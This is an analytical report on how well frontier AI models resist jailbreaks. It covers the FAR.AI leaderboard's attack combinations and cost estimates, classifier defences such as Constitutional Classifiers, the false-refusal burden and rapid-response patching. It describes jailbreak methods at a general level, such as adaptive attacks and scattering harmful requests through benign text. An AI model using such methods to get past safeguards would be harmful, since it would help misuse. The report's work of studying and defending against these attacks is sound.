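The Institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much a company invests in defences. The correlation alone cannot establish this, since the remaining 90% could also include measurement error, the choice of attacks and unrecorded features of the models. The Institute's direct work with developers is better evidence, because protection improved where they added safeguards and stayed weak elsewhere.

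Panfilov and colleagues found a much closer link between knowledge scores and robustness, but their attackers were language models using one family of methods. A weak model may be unable to jailbreak a strong one, while a person can bring skills that a knowledge test does not measure. The commercial systems in the Institute's tests also differed greatly in how well they were protected. A model's greater capability can even help the attacker when a weaker monitoring model cannot follow the conversation, as Wei and colleagues warned.

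### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI designed its *AI Security Leaderboard* to test every model against the same attacks. Its researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the techniques instead of copying published prompts, because developers tend to patch the exact wording of a popular attack. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested 1,000 combinations that a program assembled at random and another 500 that one experienced red-teamer chose.

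There were 72 requests in each of five threat domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half asked for technical information that is dangerous whatever the stated reason for asking. The other half were less technical but plainly harmful.

Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers worked in three stages:

1. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four.
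2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests in the same domain and again required a success rate of 50%.
3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of them, or 54 requests, counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one domain. The average cost is the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

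| Model | Random search (1,000 tried) | Expert guidance (500 tried) | Average cost, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any one model, so a determined attacker might do better.

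Expert knowledge mostly made attacks on known weak points more effective. For these two models, the ranking of the ten model-domain pairs by success rate was almost the same under random and expert-guided attacks (rank correlation 0.93). A developer could therefore find many of the weak points with a cheap automatic search.

Newer versions did not always do better. The researchers also tested Grok 4.3 and, with expert guidance, found ten universal jailbreaks for it in biology. They found none for Grok 4.5 in biology, but they found at least as many as for Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. They found no universal jailbreaks in any domain for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

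### How far to trust the zeros

A model that scores zero in this test may still have complied with some requests, because the test counts only universal jailbreaks. A technique that worked on half of a domain's requests would not count, though it could still be very useful to an attacker.

The 75% threshold is harder to reach than it looks because the automatic grader misses nearly a quarter of harmful answers. A jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests for its expected score to reach 75%. In biology, the grader missed a third of the harmful answers that people had identified, so even a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would average only 67%. If the misses were independent, such a jailbreak would reach the required 54 successes less than one time in ten.

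The real effect is probably smaller. The ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 did pass, perhaps because very effective jailbreaks produce full, explicit answers that the grader detects more easily. Still, a count of zero jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than a count of zero in cybersecurity, where the grader missed only 11.4%.

Grading errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the strongest and weakest models. Reviewers for the *AI Security Leaderboard* read 200 randomly chosen answers from preliminary attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second review, found no successful jailbreaks. The same reviewers confirmed 246 successful jailbreaks in a sample of 400 answers from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although that sample deliberately included many apparent successes.

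The test does not establish how dangerous the answers were, because the graders checked for specific, usable-looking instructions but nobody checked whether those instructions would work. FAR.AI argues that the differences between models are too large for this limitation to change the ranking.

### Where the $14,200 comes from

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, and fifty minor variations on one idea are not much easier to find than a single version. FAR.AI therefore made a second cost estimate that takes both points into account. Slightly simplified, it is

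$$\text{cost}=\bar c\cdot m\cdot\frac{N}{W}\cdot R$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- *c̄* is the average price of one attempt.
- *m* is the average number of attempts spent on each combination. The imagined attacker tries a combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise confirms it on 103. That number gives an 80% chance of recognising a jailbreak that works 85% of the time as better than the 75% standard, with a 5% risk of passing one that only just meets it.
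- *N* is the number of combinations tested, and *W* is the number expected to pass both checks. *N*/*W* is then the average number of combinations the attacker goes through before finding a universal jailbreak.
- *R* corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 when the successful combinations are all distinct, and larger when they resemble one another.

The next table gives the resulting estimates.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
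|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

When no combination passes, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI then replaces *W* with −ln(0.05), or about 3. The same reasoning limits the failure rate after 1,000 clean tests. If more than about 0.3% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would very probably have included one. An attacker sampling from the same collection would therefore have to test at least 330 combinations on average, at a cost of about $14,200.

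The bound is the same for all twelve results in which FAR.AI found no working combination, including those for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. It depends on how much FAR.AI tested, so it can't be used to tell whether Claude Fable 5 is better protected than GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also a bound on the average cost. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100, at less than a third of that average.

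The dollar figures depend heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the average cost of a cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5 at $24, while the second estimate is $206. When the researchers varied how many requests the attacker used for the first check, the median estimate across domains for Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from $285 to about $3,300. The ranking of the models did not change and is more reliable than the dollar figures.

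Above all, the bound covers only attackers who search this collection at random, not those who invent new techniques or adjust their attacks after seeing how the model responds.

### Attacks that adapt

FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of the test because running a separate search against each model would have cost too much. Some of its attacks included a second message, but the researchers had fixed its wording in advance. The *AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop succeeding.

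Excluding adaptive attacks favours the models at the top. The weaker models already fail against fixed attacks, so adding adaptive ones could hardly change how they are judged. The main open question for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is how well they withstand adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues used such attacks to break defences that had reported attack success rates near zero.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attacks on the two Claude models. The attacks came from four families and used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three other models judged every apparent success by majority vote. Both Claude models resisted most of the attacks. Fixed attempts to disguise a request almost always failed, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated tries, so a test limited to fixed attacks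 misses much of what still works. The ten categories extend beyond the subjects that Anthropic protects most heavily, so these successes do not show that either model has a universal jailbreak for biological weapons.

### Why the two results can both be true

The Institute's experts could spend hours developing a new attack for one system, while FAR.AI tried a fixed set of low-effort attacks on several. A system can resist all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations and still have a universal jailbreak that an expert would find in a day. The newer system the Institute tested required a new jailbreak, which a collection of known techniques is likely to miss.

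The Institute has also worked with more information than an ordinary attacker would have. For tests of its protections against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the Institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off some protections so the testers could examine others separately. FAR.AI used the models through the same kind of interface as a paying customer.

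Comparing expert hours with FAR.AI's lower bound in dollars is also misleading, because the bound is for an unguided search and skilled people rarely search that way. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time would cost $1,400, a tenth of the bound.

The UK AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent models with weak protections, and FAR.AI found the same seven months later. The Institute's record is a good reason to expect that universal jailbreaks exist for the strongest systems too, but its report covers models released up to October 2025, so it does not prove that Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol has one.

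### Claude Fable 5 outside the leaderboard

Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. The public programme drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media's report on the model's system card, which describes its safety tests. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks for particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and more open to legitimate use. A private programme received 2,000 submissions and produced none. The security firm 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware with an earlier Claude model behind Fable's safeguards, but failed.

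A thousand hours of paid searching had apparently not established how well the model would hold up in public. Three days after its release, the US government restricted it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, and FAR.AI tested the model two weeks later.

A hacker also claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch, but the company replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Outsiders find such disputes hard to judge because publishing the method would help attackers, while withholding it leaves readers with only the finder's word. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers also lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to the companies that could confirm and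 fix them. A claimed jailbreak, whether of one model or all of them, should count as a lead to investigate until someone independent has reproduced it.

### Later OpenAI models

The July leaderboard predates Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Its ranking may not hold for them, because even a small update can change what a model refuses.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, refused a fixed set of jailbreaks at high rates when tested without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround it in normal use. Automated attackers wrote the jailbreaks, which covered biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half came from an attacker whose work OpenAI had kept out of the training data, to check whether the model's resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks.

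In a separate announcement, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the system card's fixed tests, OpenAI had told the attackers to defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly. If the cyber tests were built the same way, the comparison overstates the improvement. Astra's remaining failures also matter more than those of earlier models, because it is the first model that OpenAI rates as having "Critical" cybersecurity capability. With suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

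GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% and its perfect record on the leaderboard come from tests that used different attacks and counted different things. OpenAI's figure is the share of requests refused, apparently by the model itself. FAR.AI tested the service that customers use, with whatever extra protection OpenAI had added, and counted only jailbreaks that worked on most of a domain's requests. Safeguards outside the model may explain part of the difference, but it is unclear from these results how much.

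OpenAI also ran the kind of test that FAR.AI had left out, in which automated attackers held conversations with Astra and changed their approach in response to its answers. For each limit of *n* attempts, the model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of them. This is demanding because even a small chance of failure per attempt adds up over many attempts. OpenAI reports that the attackers were quite different from those used in Astra's training, and that Astra did better against them than earlier models did.

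Outside testers found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards. Versions with the full safeguards refused requests for help with evading screening throughout the testing. An early version without the biological classifiers rarely refused them, although the corresponding version of GPT-6 Astra had. After SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

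The test used plain requests, so it shows little about how GPT-6.2 Astra responds to a skilled jailbreaker. It does show that refusal training can weaken from one version to the next while the finished product seems unchanged. A tester without access to the version without classifiers would have missed the problem.

### What imperfect protection can buy

If experts can eventually break every system, the value of safeguards depends on what delaying them achieves. The UK AI Security Institute points out that better algorithms and more efficient computing keep making it cheaper to build a system with any given ability. Abilities that only a few companies' models have today will therefore spread to many developers, some of whom will not add safeguards, and no safeguard on today's best models can prevent this.

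Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can still delay when misuse becomes cheap and easy. The Institute calls the time gained an *adaptation buffer*, which runs from when defenders know of or anticipate a dangerous ability to when malicious actors can use it in practice. In the meantime, governments can write rules, hospitals and software companies can prepare, and other people can use the same ability for good. Safeguards don't have to be unbreakable to provide this time, because one that takes an expert seven hours to jailbreak still keeps a dangerous ability from most people who might misuse it.

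The Institute estimates that the best open models lag the best closed ones by four to eight months. Unless defenders anticipate a new ability before a leading closed model first shows it, they may have only about that long to prepare before an open-weight model offers the same ability without effective safeguards.

One weakly protected competitor can end the buffer sooner. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so security across the industry depends heavily on the weakest models within reach. If a well-protected model gains a dangerous ability in January, a poorly protected rival in March, and open-weight models in July, the buffer lasts two months instead of six. FAR.AI did not measure whether the jailbroken answers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are as useful as those the stronger systems withhold, so it is unclear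 how much their weaker safeguards shorten the buffer.

FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which would require developers to use reasonable, up-to-date defences so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces usable help in the five domains. Some companies already use these defences, so it would be hard for others to call the standard unachievable. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. The standard would expose developers who had left known gaps open, but it would not establish that a model is secure.

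The standard's first version tests only harmful requests, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would pass that domain. Companies could meet the standard partly by refusing legitimate questions from chemists and security researchers, so a fair comparison would have to report false refusals alongside jailbreaks. The standard also leaves adaptive attacks for later versions.

The buffer looks most secure in biology. Companies have put the most work into safeguards there, and the Institute's experts needed the longest in that domain. FAR.AI's random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, though its grader was also most likely to miss one in biology.

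## What do safeguards outside the model add?

A company that runs a model as a service can add safeguards beyond the model's own refusals, such as classifiers and checks on who is using it. Engineers call this *defence in depth*, which means using several imperfect layers of protection so that one may stop what another lets through. For example, when the refusals of an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had weakened, its biological classifiers stopped what the model failed to refuse.

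### What each layer could catch

| Layer | Failure of refusal training it could catch | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The model answers because a harmless-looking instruction conflicts with refusing | Requests in a form it cannot interpret |
| Output classifier | The model has already begun a harmful answer | Answers that look harmless by themselves |
| Monitor of the model's reasoning | The model invents an innocent excuse for the user | Harmful answers with unremarkable reasoning |
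| Monitor of the model's activations | The model registers harm internally but complies | Attacks that also weaken the internal signal |
| Later review of traffic | The user spreads a harmful project over many requests | Harm done before the review |
| Account bans | The user keeps trying until one attempt works | The same person with a new account |
| Verified access | The danger depends on who is asking | Misuse by someone who passed the check |

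Unlike the model it protects, an input classifier is not trained to be helpful, so the conflict that Wei and colleagues called competing objectives should rarely arise. Mismatched generalization can still occur, because the classifier's training data are also limited. An output classifier makes shallow refusal training less of a problem, because it checks later tokens in an answer as well as the first few.

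The benefit of adding a layer depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the others. Suppose two layers each miss 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 5% get past both and the second layer adds nothing. When both layers miss a share *p* and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, the general formula is

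$$\Pr(\text{both miss})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With *p* = 0.05, a correlation of 0.5 gives about 2.6%, ten times the independent figure.

The model and its safeguards are likely to share some failures. A developer may build a classifier from the same model family as the model it protects, and a kind of text that is rare in one training set may well be rare in the other. Attackers also look for inputs that defeat every layer at once. A second layer therefore helps most when it works differently from the first. The *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends screening inputs, reasoning and outputs separately so that each check can catch what the others miss.

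### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, is the most detailed published account of a classifier system. The system was meant to stop universal jailbreaks that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

The classifiers start from a *constitution*, a set of rules in ordinary language that lists what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the blocked list includes purifying restricted chemicals. Without the allowed list, the classifiers would block far more harmless questions.

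A language model without refusal training then writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers add translations, rewordings and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, and use a model to generate more attacks. They also include harmless requests from a separate collection. Because the training data comes from the rules, Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the rules and retraining, without collecting real examples of misuse.

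Finally, the researchers finetune two language models on these data. One, the input classifier, reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the protected model writes it and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore see the answer as it is written, instead of waiting for a check on the whole answer.

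For an answer of *T* tokens, the main part of the output classifier's training objective is to minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\ell(y,\,p_k)$$

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, *p*<sub>k</sub> is the estimate after *k* tokens, and the loss *ℓ* is small when the estimate is close to *y*. During training, the researchers gradually replace *p*<sub>k</sub> with the highest estimate up to token *k*. This matches how the system is used, where one high estimate ends the answer and nobody can take back text the user has already seen.

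### The tests of 2025

Anthropic first paid outsiders to attack a prototype. It offered up to $15,000 for a technique that got answers to ten CBRN questions, and about 183 people actively took part. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six.

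The prototype was far too strict to be a product, because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. Many of the best attacks exploited the grader more than the classifiers, for instance with very long answers that matched many items on its checklist. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, so even good classifiers depend on the software around them to act on their decisions in time.

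Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a novice making a weapon would need many correct answers in a row. By a stricter standard of detail, their most successful attacker got six of the ten answers. Someone with a 60% chance at each step of a ten-step process would complete all ten 0.6% of the time (0.6<sup>10</sup>). This calculation assumes the steps are independent and the attacker cannot fill the gaps from a textbook or another chatbot, so it probably overstates the protection.

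The researchers also measured each layer's effect on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. The attack success rate, here the share of prompts that got a harmful answer, was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% with refusal training. It fell to 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even the unprotected model's rate was low, probably because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of many questions to get past the classifiers. Refusal training had little effect on these prompts because people had written them to defeat it.

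A second version had smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and rules for chemical weapons only. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same research, reports a test on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. A version with the broader CBRN rules refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, which suggests that wider coverage considerably increases refusals.

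In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system protected by these classifiers. Over seven days, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a novice could otherwise learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a company defending a real product could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

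### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced two weaknesses of the first system to reading inputs and outputs separately. The input classifier could miss a harmful request when its parts were scattered through harmless material, and the output classifier could miss a harmful answer whose meaning was clear only alongside the question. They replaced the two with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request.

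The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers added one that needs less compute in front of it. This first classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of the traffic, to the better classifier. Frequent false alarms are acceptable in the first classifier because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, which reuses activations the protected model already produces. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

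Training the probe raised a difficulty, because a harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentences. If such openings were equally common in both, ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for them towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each position *t* in an answer the weight

$$w_t=\frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s}e^{z_s/\tau}}$$

where *z*<sub>t</sub> is the probe's score, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and *τ* controls how unequal the weights are. With *τ* = 1, the value they used, a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore rate a harmless opening as harmless and still learn to react strongly when the dangerous part arrives. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight and so a heavy penalty.

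The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
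| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

The cost saving is certain, but the security gain is less so. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in almost a million attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first. This is better evidence that reading both sides of a conversation helps.

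The final system's layers are also less correlated. On about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers' scores, and used less compute. Anthropic adds that a model's internal activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. That may be true, but Kirch and colleagues found that probes did poorly on kinds of jailbreak they weren't trained on, so the red-team results are the better reason for confidence.

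### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

A classifier scores each exchange, and the company chooses the score at which to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberately strict threshold, at which the cybersecurity classifiers also block a band of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band the *safety margin* and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

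Blocking borderline requests as a safety margin makes some jailbreaks less useful. Suppose a system blocks every request with a danger score above 0.2, and a jailbreak lowers scores by 0.1. A borderline request scored at 0.25 now gets through, but a plainly dangerous one scored at 0.9 is still blocked. An attacker needs a much stronger technique to get the requests that Anthropic most wants to block past the system.

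Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until there are better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
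| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware to understand it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic wanted to block Fable 5 from finding high-risk software flaws, meaning those that no widely available model could find. It wanted to let Fable 5 find the others, which it considered low-risk, so that defenders could repair them. As other models improve, flaws will move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one even if Fable 5 doesn't change.

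No classifier can tell from the text alone whether a request in the high-risk category is legitimate, because a security consultant and a criminal may send the same one. Only the consultant has the network owner's permission. For this reason, Anthropic gives some vetted organisations Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer restrictions.

### What false positives cost

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers it and the system notifies the user. This is less annoying than a refusal. At launch, Anthropic reported that this fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

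Even a tiny error rate affects many people when real misuse is rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them are serious attempts to get dangerous help. A classifier catches 95% of those attempts and wrongly blocks 0.05% of everything else, which is the final 2026 system's refusal rate. It blocks 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. The chance that a blocked request was dangerous is

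$$\frac{95}{95+5{,}000}\approx 1.9\%$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.38%, the daily number of harmless requests blocked would be about 38,000.

Five thousand mistakes among 10 million requests matter more because they fall unevenly across users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions. If all 5,000 mistakes fell on 50,000 daily requests about chemistry, chemists would have one request in ten wrongly refused, while most other users would notice nothing.

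The same arithmetic makes it unwise to ban an account after a single flag. Waiting for several flags helps if the mistakes are random, since a typical user is unlikely to be wrongly flagged three times. It helps much less with a toxicologist, whose ordinary work may set off the classifier every day, so someone has to read the conversations before deciding whether to ban the account.

Such reviews reduce privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. After complaints, it announced a system in which business customers keep the data in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves.

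### The changes to Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with broad classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's tests had shown that the model could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere. Anthropic judged that launching with these classifiers was better than delaying the model for everyone by weeks or months.

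In August 2026 the company narrowed these safeguards. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it could give health professionals more support.

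Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and risky research, but the announcement gives no figure for how many it misses. The 85% therefore measures the gain to users but not any loss of security. A better classifier can block fewer harmless requests while catching as many harmful ones, whereas raising the threshold would let more of both through.

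Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists and drug developers still could not use Fable 5 for much of their work. Legitimate research in these fields can involve dangerous materials. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Someone with bad intentions can present a dangerous task as research of this kind, and no amount of retraining will make that easy to detect.

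For such users, Anthropic is turning to verified access. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next version, describes one programme for security professionals and another for life scientists. It also reports that users of Anthropic's coding tool had about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, but still not to write code to exploit them.

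### Safe completions

OpenAI has tried to reduce the burden on honest users by changing how it trains the model itself. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal training gives too much weight to the user's apparent intent. They gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. It fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the more suspicious-sounding one, although full answers to both would be equally dangerous.

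*Safe-completion training*, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead. The model learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance without the dangerous details, and a refusal that offers a safer alternative. In reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer is

$$r=h\cdot s$$

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0 earns nothing. A bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 earns 0.1, and a safe general overview with *h* = 0.6 earns 0.6. If the reward were the sum of the two scores, the dangerous answer would earn 1 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would barely distinguish them. Multiplying the scores means that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a seriously unsafe answer.

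The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting another approach. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse when a user states a harmful purpose, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. They compared o3 with GPT-5, and they compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. In the smaller pair, safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety on plainly malicious ones about the same. Across the experiments, models trained this way were more helpful and their remaining failures were less severe.

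The controlled comparison is good evidence that the training caused the gain on ambiguous requests. But the prompts came from ordinary use, not from people adapting their attacks to the new training, so the improvement may be smaller against a skilled attacker. Judging one answer at a time also cannot reveal a dangerous project spread over many harmless-looking answers. Detecting such a project is a task for later review. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes safe completions as part of a broader shift from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

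### Rapid response

Determined testers have also beaten classifier defences, including an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' own system, as they acknowledge. Developers have responded mainly by paying people to report new jailbreaks and then fixing the weaknesses. Davies says his team at the UK AI Security Institute found attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences and worked with both companies to fix the weaknesses. Anthropic says testing by the British and American government institutes materially improved its security. It also runs a permanent reward programme for universal jailbreaks, which it says tests whether its classifiers stop the attacks and whether its monitoring detects them.

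Peng, Michael and colleagues (*Rapid Response*, 2024) measured how much a developer can learn from a single reported jailbreak. They took one successful example of each of six kinds of attack and had a language model write many similar ones aimed at other harmful requests. They then retrained an input classifier on these examples and harmless requests. The average success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on versions altered to imitate attackers' attempts to get around the fix. Refusals of harmless requests hardly increased.

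Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. Without them, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time across both tests, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. But the researchers had chosen the altered versions in advance, so nobody was adapting their attacks to the repaired classifier. Adaptive attacks have succeeded against other defences, which suggests that a real attacker would succeed more often.

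A developer also has to notice a jailbreak before fixing it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that jailbreaks change fairly gradually, so a regularly retrained detector has a chance to keep up. For radically new attacks, it adds a second method that looks for signs that a model has broken its safety rules, whatever the attack looks like. This method was less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar attacks.

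If a developer fixes a jailbreak within two days, an attacker whose project takes weeks of questions loses access early in the project. But an attacker who needs only one answer may already have it by then. Peng and colleagues therefore warn against relying on rapid response alone where a single output could directly cause serious harm.

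## Can jailbreaks bring back knowledge that was unlearned?

Refusal training, classifiers and rapid fixes try to stop a model from revealing dangerous knowledge, but they leave that knowledge in the model. Unlearning is meant to remove it. If unlearning worked, a developer would not have to stop every jailbreak, because a jailbroken model would lack the knowledge a malicious user needs. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *The WMDP Benchmark* for models that companies host, where the company would remove hazardous knowledge before offering the model to users.

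The idea of unlearning comes from privacy law. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* that European and Californian rules let people ask for the deletion of their personal data. Deleting the file does not change a model that has already learned from it.

### What counts as forgetting

Unlearning divides the training data into a *forget set*, which holds the material to remove, and a *retain set*, which holds everything else. The ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the forget set. A developer could get one by retraining from scratch on the retain set alone, but this usually costs far too much. Unlearning methods are attempts to approximate that model with a short round of finetuning.

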